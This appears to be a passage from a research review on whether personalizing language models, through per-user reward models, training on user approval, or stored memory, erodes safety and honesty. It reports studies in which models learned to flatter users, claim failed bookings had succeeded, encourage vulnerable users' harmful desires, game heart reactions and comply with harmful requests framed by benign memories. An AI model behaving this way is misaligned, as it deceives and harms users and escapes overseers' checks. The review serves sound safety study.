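| Personal-LLM, individual | 77% | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 73% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% |

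On TL;DR, the individual models lost almost no safety but fitted the users hardly any better. On the other two datasets, they fitted the users much better and lost safety. Dong and colleagues summarize the decline as up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but in their detailed scores, the individual models lost at most 10 percentage points on safety and 7 on reasoning. The 20-point drop was in ordinary chat.

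The pooled models, which do not personalize, lost more safety than the individual ones on every dataset, so catering to individuals can't be the whole cause. Much of the loss probably comes from retraining a reward model on data that has little to do with safety, and contradictory data seems to make this worse. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model was trained on users whose preferences cancel out, so its weights changed but it learned nothing about those users. The conditional model also failed to tell the P-SOUPS users apart, and it had the same safety score of 70%. For a provider deciding whether to personalize, the relevant comparison is still with the model before fitting, and by that standard safety fell on two of the three datasets.

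A 10-point drop is also larger than it looks, because the share of safety pairs that the model ranked wrongly rose from 8% to 18%, and those are the pairs that would push a policy toward harm. Suppose that every reward gap is 4β in one direction or the other, and that π_0 complies with 1% of harmful requests. The best policy for a reward model that is wrong on 8% of requests would then comply about 3% of the time, compared with about 6% for one that is wrong on 18%. Correct rankings do little to offset this, because they can only lower a rate that was already 1%. Real gaps vary, and RewardBench does not report them because it records only which answer scored higher.

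The results have other limits. Two of the datasets are synthetic, and their users never contradict themselves, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The main accuracy experiments used between 1,000 and 100,000 training samples, far more than most people would provide. The safety scores cover only the pooled, individual and conditional models, not the methods designed for personalization. Most importantly, Dong and colleagues tested reward models and did not train a policy on any of them.

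### How methods share information between users

A provider that has only a few comparisons from each person must also use data from other users to fit that person's reward model. This could help safety, because if nearly everyone prefers a refusal over bomb-making instructions, a new user's reward model could start with that preference. Whether it keeps the preference depends on how the method combines the shared part of the model with the personal part.

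**Personalized RM** comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, who developed the approach for training policies. Each user has an embedding, a list of learned numbers that the model reads along with the request. The embedding is the sum e_u = e₀ + o_u, where e₀ is common to all users and o_u is one user's offset. A new user about whom nothing is known gets e₀ alone. In the reward-model version that Dong and colleagues tested, training minimizes

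L = −E[ α·log P(y_w beats y_l | x, u) + (1 − α)·log P(y_w beats y_l | x, u₀) ]

The first term rewards the model for predicting a choice given the identity of the user who made it. The second does the same for that choice with a generic user, u₀, in place of the real one. With α = 1 only the personal term remains, and with α = 0 the method reduces to ordinary pooled training. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their simulated experiments.

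Li and colleagues suggest that the shared embedding e₀ captures what users have in common on "topics like factuality and safety". The loss encourages this only to a limited extent. Both of its terms use the same comparisons, so if none of them involve harmful requests, the model learns nothing about harm from either term. If some do, the generic term trains the model toward something like a majority vote, as Li and colleagues prove for ordinary reward models. When nine users in ten choose the refusal, its generic score is about 2.2 points higher. But the tenth user's answers are scored with e₀ + o_u, and the personal term trains the offset o_u to reverse that preference. The weight α sets how much each term counts during training, but it does not guarantee the common view a minimum share of the score for a particular user.

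In practice, the common part does pull predictions somewhat toward the majority. One of the simulated users in Personal-LLM disagreed with the majority on about two thirds of the pairs. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, Personalized RM 57% and the user's own individual model 71%. Dong and colleagues treat the shortfall as a failure to protect minority views, which is right when the disagreement is over taste. If the same user had unusual views about harm, the pull toward the majority would be a benefit, but the loss does not distinguish between these cases.

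**LoRe** (low-rank reward modeling, not to be confused with LoRA adapters) imposes a stricter structure. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small number B of common rewards, R₁ to R_B, and give each user a weighted average of them:

r_u(x,y) = w₁·R₁(x,y) + … + w_B·R_B(x,y), where every w is at least 0 and they sum to 1

In the LoRe experiments, an existing reward model turned each request and answer into 4,096 numbers, and each common reward was a learned weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers chose B, the number of common rewards, by testing values between 2 and 50. For each new user, they fitted only the weights on the common rewards, which takes very little data. On PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people from 75 countries, new users supplied about four comparisons each. LoRe predicted 71% of their remaining choices, compared with 61% for a pooled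 model.

This structure has a useful consequence for safety that Bose and colleagues do not discuss. Because the user's reward is an average of the common rewards, the user's gap Δ is the same average of their gaps, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If every common reward scores the refusal at least one point above the harmful answer, so does every user's reward, whatever choices that user makes. A provider could then check the B common rewards instead of millions of user rewards.

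The guarantee fails if even one common reward favors the harmful answer. For example, if the refusal leads by 2 points in one reward and by 0.5 in another but trails by 3 in a third, a user with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has a reward that favors the harmful answer by 1.3 points. If the third reward mainly captures a liking for blunt answers, a few comparisons of emails could put most of the weight on it, even if the user never expressed a view about harm. LoRe's training does not rule out such a reward, because it chooses the common rewards only to predict users' choices. Bose and colleagues measured how well the method predicts those choices but did not test safety.

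Similar methods drop the restrictions on the weights. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a user's reward is also a weighted sum of common rewards, but the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. A weight of −1 turns a reward that favors refusal by 2 points into one that favors the harmful answer by 2 points. A weight of 3 triples the gap. Training penalizes large weights, which makes extreme weights less likely but sets no limit on their size. The method needs only 10 to 20 answers from a new user, and real users preferred the resulting responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

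*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a good common starting point for the weights, then adjusts it to each user in a few training steps. If a user provides little feedback, their weights stay close to the starting point and keep most of whatever penalty for harm it contains. More feedback can move them further. Cai and colleagues leave safety to future work and suggest global constraints or a shared safety model, which would amount to adding a separate safety score to the user's reward.

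### From reward models to trained policies

A policy can take a personal preference much further than the user did. Li and colleagues took ten annotators from the TL;DR dataset and changed three annotators' choices to always favor the shorter of two summaries. They then trained a policy on all ten annotators' choices with a personalized version of DPO. For those three users, the policy returned empty answers, which no real user would want, even though the training data contained only reasonable summaries. Li and colleagues had predicted this because always picking the shorter answer implies an unlimited reward for brevity. A consistent preference for answers without caveats might similarly lead a policy to stop refusing, but the experiment did not test harmful requests.

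Scores on a benchmark for reward models also poorly predict what a policy will do. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked six general reward models by how well they picked the answer that met a particular user's stated needs. They then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each reward model and ranked the policies by how well their own answers met those needs. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For two earlier benchmarks, it was only 0.03 and 0.14. With just six models, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues stress that their benchmark was better at identifying the top models. They measured fit to the user, not safety, but there is no obvious reason why RewardBench's safety scores should predict a policy's refusals any better.

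Few researchers have trained policies on personal preferences and then tested their safety. The closest experiments fit models to a value or a group of people instead of an individual. Arora and colleagues took four public preference datasets and selected the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed a given value, such as honesty or humor. They labeled that answer as preferred, even where the original raters had rejected it. For each of 15 values, they trained LoRA adapters with DPO on eight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, and used the system prompt to tell the models to express the value. They then gave the trained models 500 harmful instructions.

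Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made the models refuse more often. Training for creativity made them refuse less often, and it did more damage than training for deception or violence. Part of the reason may be that the creativity training was more effective. It used about 31,000 pairs, compared with 1,800 for deception and 640 for violence, and the models trained for violence expressed it in only about 3% of their ordinary answers. Reversed pairs may also have contributed. About half of the creativity pairs were reversed to favor the answer that raters had rejected, and some of those answers may have been unsafe, because two of the source datasets were built partly to teach harmlessness.

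This result is worrying because ordinary users are much more likely to want creativity than violence. But the results for empathy and honesty show that fitting a preference does not always weaken refusals. The size of the effect probably depends on β, because a lower β made the models express the trained value much more. Creativity appeared in 51% of answers at β = 0.01 and 10% at β = 0.9. The models had both new weights and a system prompt when given the harmful instructions, so the refusal results do not separate the effects of the two.

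Choi and colleagues found a more general loss in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that expressed human values such as benevolence or achievement, rather than on preference pairs. These models were more prone to harmful behavior than models without fine-tuning, but only slightly riskier than models fine-tuned on other data. As with the pooled reward models, most of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind, and a smaller part from the values.

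Groups offer a somewhat closer comparison, because the judgments come from real people. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Models fine-tuned on the ratings of different social groups behaved differently. Because toxicity was among the qualities rated, a common penalty for harm learned from users would depend on which users supplied the ratings.

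## Does training on users' approval make a model less honest?

Many users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down during a chat. Training on those reactions can make a model less honest, and it probably helped make ChatGPT so flattering in April 2025 that OpenAI had to reverse the change. How much honesty suffers depends on who gives the approval and what they are asking about. One person's reactions to answers about their own beliefs are probably among the riskier kinds of data to train on.

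### How approval comes to reward agreement

Users react to an answer before they can find out whether it was good advice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on such reactions favors answers that feel supportive in the moment, such as those that accept the user's description of a problem, even if they leave the user worse off later. They report no new experiment.

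*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes mathematically when this happens, treating the reward model and the policy separately.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The main theorem, in the notation used for π_u above, gives the change in how often the model agrees:

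P_π(A = 1) − P_π₀(A = 1) = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers that the starting model π_0 would give, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over those answers. In words, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β) than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side simplifies to

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

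where p is the share of π_0's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among the correcting ones.

Suppose π_0 agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, β = 1, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then raises agreement to 40%. If π_0 agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to 2.7%. A model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes is therefore fairly well protected, unless the reward gap is larger or β is smaller.

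Average scores can mislead because the exponential gives very high scores so much weight. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections score higher on average, and with a strong penalty (β = 5), training makes agreement rarer. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), training makes agreement more common, because the few agreeing answers that score 5 outweigh all the rest. A reward model that reduces sycophancy under light training can therefore increase it under heavier training.

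Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap comes only from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Its direction depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs. If the average is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers the higher mean score, and light training increases agreement. If it is negative, the reverse holds. This result assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. Because the direction depends on average log-odds, a simple count of wins can mislead. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and the reward model slightly favors correction.

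If raters tend to favor answers that support whoever is asking, the reward model can give higher scores to agreement with each of two users who hold opposite views. This can happen even if the raters don't lean toward one side of the debate.

### What existing reward models favor

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

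They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and more truthful on the others. Since they used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers, this result mostly follows from the method. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, which is better evidence about real training.

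The 30–40% figure is more informative. These reward models favored the truth on most of the questions, so preference training should make a model more honest about some things and less honest about others.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favor agreement because they want to be supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when a model is personalized using its user's feedback. They did not test this prediction.

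As a rough illustration, suppose that half of all raters hold some misconception, and that everyone picks the answer that matches their own belief 90% of the time. In a pooled dataset, the two halves cancel out, and the reward model scores the misconception and the truth equally. If the data comes from one person who holds the misconception, the reward model scores the false answer 2.2 points higher. Pooling therefore prevents any one person's errors from setting the reward, though it doesn't make the model honest in this case.

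The theory also suggests a remedy: subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is β·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not train a model with it. Using it requires a detector that can recognize even implied agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

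### Repeated training on simulated approval

The theory concerns factual errors, but an earlier experiment tested what happens when users approve of something worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the approval of simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both using KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so does not need pairs of answers to compare. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

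The experiment had four settings, each with users whose approval was a poor guide to what was good for them:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drinking, theft or violence | Encourage the desire, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
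| Advice on actions | A pleasant experience after taking a risk, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wanted approval for taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

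The original model rarely behaved this way, apart from some of its advice on actions and a fair amount of political agreement. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not all real therapy clients would reward encouragement to drink, so the researchers also tested that setting with mostly sensible simulated users, who approved of good advice. The profiles described sensible users as independent and vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

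When vulnerable users differed from sensible users only in liking red rather than blue, the model learned to target them even faster than when they were described as gullible. When the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, the model could still partly tell the two groups apart from their replies, though it made more mistakes. Its conversations were harmful with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of sensible users. These further tests used equal numbers of vulnerable and sensible users, so they don't show that such weak clues would be enough to find a 2% minority.

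Williams and colleagues trained one shared model, so the differences in how it treated users came entirely from the content of the conversation. They expect separate adapters for each user to make the effects worse, but they did not test this. The prediction is plausible because an adapter trained on a vulnerable user's approval doesn't have to learn whom to target, and its training includes no feedback from less vulnerable users to discourage the behavior.

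The simulation's design also made harm more likely. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't establish how often approval training would cause harm in a real product. It does show that safety training may fail when the reward favors harm, and that a small group of users can be enough to teach a model harmful behavior toward that group.

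### Why safety data and filtering helped only partly

Continuing safety training alongside the approval training does not always prevent harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public collections of judgments about helpful and harmful answers. In therapy-style conversations, harmful behavior remained common even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

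A likely reason is that the two kinds of data covered different situations. The model could learn to answer the requests in the safety collections safely and still encourage vulnerable users, because no example in those collections contradicted that behavior. Safety examples drawn from therapy conversations might have worked better.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a longer written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly best.

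Filtering failed partly because the judge missed subtle manipulation in booking help and advice on actions. It stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This happened even though the judge could see the failed tool calls and had instructions that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

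In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that passed. Presumably the remaining answers that catered most to the user's wishes earned the best ratings, so each round moved the model in the same direction.

### Why standard evaluations missed the behavior

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on vulnerable users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapy conversations remained harmful.

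The tests did not include the situations in which the models misbehaved. One sycophancy test asked quiz questions with a hint about what the user believed, another asked for feedback on poems, arguments and math solutions, and the toxicity test had the model complete sentences. None included a dependent user asking permission to gamble. However, the harmful behavior spread beyond the training prompts. A model trained only to give advice on actions also lied about bookings, so a broader set of tests might have caught the behavior.

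When a model trained on therapy conversations reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, it often showed a willingness to manipulate the user. But it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Approval from real users

Experiments with real people support parts of this picture in milder settings. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. Those raters judged answers to other people's questions, and the model had no information about individual raters.

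Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers ordinary users of Meta AI would mark with a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The reward model predicted hearts well, and across ten versions of the chatbot its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

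The reward model also sometimes penalized correct refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering out unsafe examples hardly helped. Han and colleagues instead relied on a separate safety reward during training, weighted at 0.3, with helpfulness at 0.7. They compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with heart reward weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

In live tests, the version that gave approval a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at both. The most visible change in the answers was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the training was pushed too far, the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts but didn't make the answers more helpful.

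Han and colleagues consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. Their results are much less alarming than the simulations, partly because they kept the safety and helpfulness rewards throughout and partly because most real users don't ask a model to approve of a theft. They also trained one model on everyone's hearts and reported averages, so they could have missed a change that affected only a few users.

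Approval training can also overshoot what users want. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chatbots for social conversation, which the company trained to increase engagement. A reward model based on user traffic scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. A reward model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. This limit guards against misjudging what users like, so it does not prevent flattery that they enjoy.

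### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a real product was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

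OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Because OpenAI calls its assessment early and the thumbs data was only one of several changes, the incident is not a clean test of approval training.

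A reward for users' approval can offset an existing reward for honesty without being very strong. Suppose the existing reward scores an honest correction one point higher than flattery, and the approval reward scores flattery two points higher than the correction. Adding the approval reward with a weight of 0.3 cuts the correction's lead to 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.5 the lead disappears, even though the original reward hasn't changed.

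OpenAI's checks before release gave mostly good results. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users seeking dangerous help. In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if the problem was flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

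Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treating behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new model first.

In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is hard to do. Anderson and colleagues point out that providers rarely learn how advice turned out, and that outcomes weeks later are a much sparser and noisier training signal than immediate reactions.

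The first statement also promised more personalization, including a choice of personalities. This can help a user who wants blunt answers. Letting users choose a style also differs from inferring it from their reactions, since people who would never ask for flattery may still reward it.

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable answers and models learn to provide them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October, tested this on three public collections of human preferences. An automated grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the researchers' on about 92% of examples.

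The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or personal claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
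| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference is for agreeing with claims that are correct. This is evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery.

This result does not rule out that human feedback makes models less honest, because the averages hide large differences between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, an open platform where people vote on answers, agreeable answers had their largest advantage in the table on moral and personal claims that were wrong. In Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries, they had a slight disadvantage on such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' instructions and assigned role matter, as well as who the raters are. The Chatbot Arena result would make sense if people are more forgiving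 of errors when they judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to tell whether this is the reason.

With the common default of β = 0.1, even a weak preference can also strongly affect a policy. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer in HH-RLHF about 59% of the time. If agreeableness alone accounted for this preference in the reward model, the best policy would multiply the more agreeable answer's odds by about 35, compared with less than 3 for Community Alignment. Both figures are too high if agreeable answers won partly because they were clearer or more accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these collections, so the actual effect is unknown.

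A model may learn to agree in general even from examples in which agreement is appropriate. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, the model sees many examples in which raters prefer the response that agrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how raters respond to each kind of claim and rebalancing the data before training.

Together with the reward-model tests by Shapira and colleagues, these results support the narrower claim that some human feedback teaches flattery on some kinds of question and can teach honesty on others. A weak average effect across many raters gives little reassurance about training on individual users, because each user's model would learn from that user's habits.

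### Flattery from automated judges and profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined two sources of flattery that involve no human ratings. The first is the automated judge, a language model that scores answers using a written rubric. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write rubrics for them. One rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

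They then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps on each rubric and on an opposite version that played the value down. The models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite version. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap was still growing when training ended. But training on a neutral rubric gave a rate of 37.9%, so emphasizing these values added only about two points to an already high rate. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

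The second source is a user profile in the prompt. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. A profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The matching profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the message.

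These numbers can't show which of the three sources matters most, because they measure different things. The preference gaps describe what people chose, while the other two results describe how models behaved. The judge experiment used one small model and a short training run, while the profile experiment used finished products. Those products had already been through preference training, which may partly explain how they respond to profiles. The profile experiment also did not directly test training on approval, because the models' weights did not change. Its users were synthetic, so the 7 points are not an estimate of how often real profiles cause flattery.

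### Training a model to be warm

Approval training tends to make models more positive, so it matters whether a friendlier style does harm by itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot answers from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

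The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Expressions of happiness or anger did not significantly change the gap.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates for these models ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13 points lower, so the warmth probably caused the errors. It is less clear which part of the warmth was responsible, because the warm answers combined empathy, informal wording and validating language. A model trained to sound caring without validating what the user says might stay more accurate.

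The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and most did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. In the fine-tuning experiments on Alpaca and Dolly, by contrast, refusals often weakened. Honesty and refusal can evidently fail separately, so a provider that tests only refusals could miss a substantial loss of honesty.

The warmth experiment did not train models on users' approval, but such training can also make them warmer. Training on users' heart reactions made Meta AI's tone bubblier, and over the 15 versions in *CharacterFlywheel*, the share of answers with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The warmth experiment can't show whether these changes in tone also made those chatbots less accurate.

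Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions can have a similar effect without any training. When they used the system prompt to ask Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o to be warmer, accuracy tended to fall, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

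## Does a stored profile or memory make a model less safe, or safer?

Unlike per-user preference optimization, a stored profile or memory changes only the model's context, so it can't damage the safety training stored in the weights. But it can convey the same preferences to the model. A user who dislikes confirmation requests can rate them poorly, which might change an adapter, or complain about them once, which might produce a memory note. Either way, the personalized model may ask for confirmation less often than the shared model would.

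In most experiments so far, added context made models less safe, but some facts about a user make them safer. The effect seems to depend on whether a fact is a reason for less caution or for more.

The reward formula behind DPO makes the two routes comparable. If π_0(y|x,M) is the safety-trained model's probability of giving an answer with a memory M in the prompt, adding M changes the answers exactly as ideal training on this reward would:

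r_M(x,y) = β · log[π_0(y|x,M) / π_0(y|x)]

A memory that makes the odds of a harmful answer 2.7 times higher has the same effect as a reward model that scores the harmful answer β above the refusal.

### Ordinary memories and harmful requests

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) test refusals most directly, in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, gives a model the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's everyday life. The memories come from long dialogues about the routines, hobbies, work and plans of ten personas, and contain nothing harmful. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) stored the dialogues and retrieved three memories for each request.

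The 750 requests cover eight categories, including hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave details that could help someone do harm. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 answers.

| Model | Harmful-response rate without memory | Range across the five memory systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
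| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. In GPT-4o's worst case, the odds of a harmful answer rose 2.4-fold, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.9β. Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, raised the rate least in four of the five models, so how a system summarizes past interactions seems to matter.

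Many of the requests are fairly mild, such as asking for the best way to get someone fired or whether the user should sell sex. A higher rate on such requests does not mean that memory makes a model more likely to give instructions for serious violence. On AdvBench, a separate set of malicious requests, one persona's memories raised the rate roughly fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.8%, but most requests were still refused.

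The privacy category is also hard to interpret. In one of its sample requests, the user asks the assistant to confirm their own address, which a memory feature arguably should do. When the researchers added addresses, phone numbers and similar details to the histories, GPT-4o's privacy rate with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%. Some of that increase may be the memory working as intended.

### How a truthful memory makes a request look innocent

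Guo and colleagues call this failure "intent legitimation." In their example, the memory system retrieved memories of a user's hiking trips in response to a malicious request. The model mistook the request for a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

Part of this inference is reasonable. Suppose that 20% of people who make a certain request about fire mean no harm, and that memories of hiking are three times as common among them as among the rest. Learning that the user hikes raises the probability of an innocent purpose from 20% to 43%. But the request is still more likely to be harmful than not, and the same instructions would also help an arsonist who hikes. The model makes a mistake if it treats a plausible innocent purpose as enough reason to comply.

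If this explanation is right, a memory should matter most when it fits the request. The PS-Bench team tested this by adding dialogues on a single theme, such as depression, illness or money trouble. GPT-4o's harmful-response rate rose mainly in the categories related to the added theme and stayed level or fell in the others. Its overall rate with LDAgent hardly changed, from 28.6% to 29.2%. GPT-4o mini's rate with LDAgent was 25.1% when one memory was retrieved for each request and 31.2% when ten were.

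Real users also phrase requests in terms of their own lives. For a harder test, the team had a language model write 1,986 requests that hid a harmful purpose behind details of a persona's possessions, plans or routines. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of them harmfully, about the same rate as for the ordinary requests. With memory, it answered an average of 25.4% harmfully across three memory systems.

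The averages hide large differences between personas. The rate rose from 15.8% to 37.1% for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally, and from 6.6% to 13.9% for Evan, whose history was mostly routine. The requests differed between personas, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of emotional dependence, but it suggests that a provider testing with bland profiles could miss the worst cases.

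### What happens inside the model

The researchers also found the direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activations that best separated malicious requests from ordinary ones, then measured where the PS-Bench requests fell along it. Harmful requests lay near the malicious end without memory, but moved toward the ordinary end when the prompt included memories.

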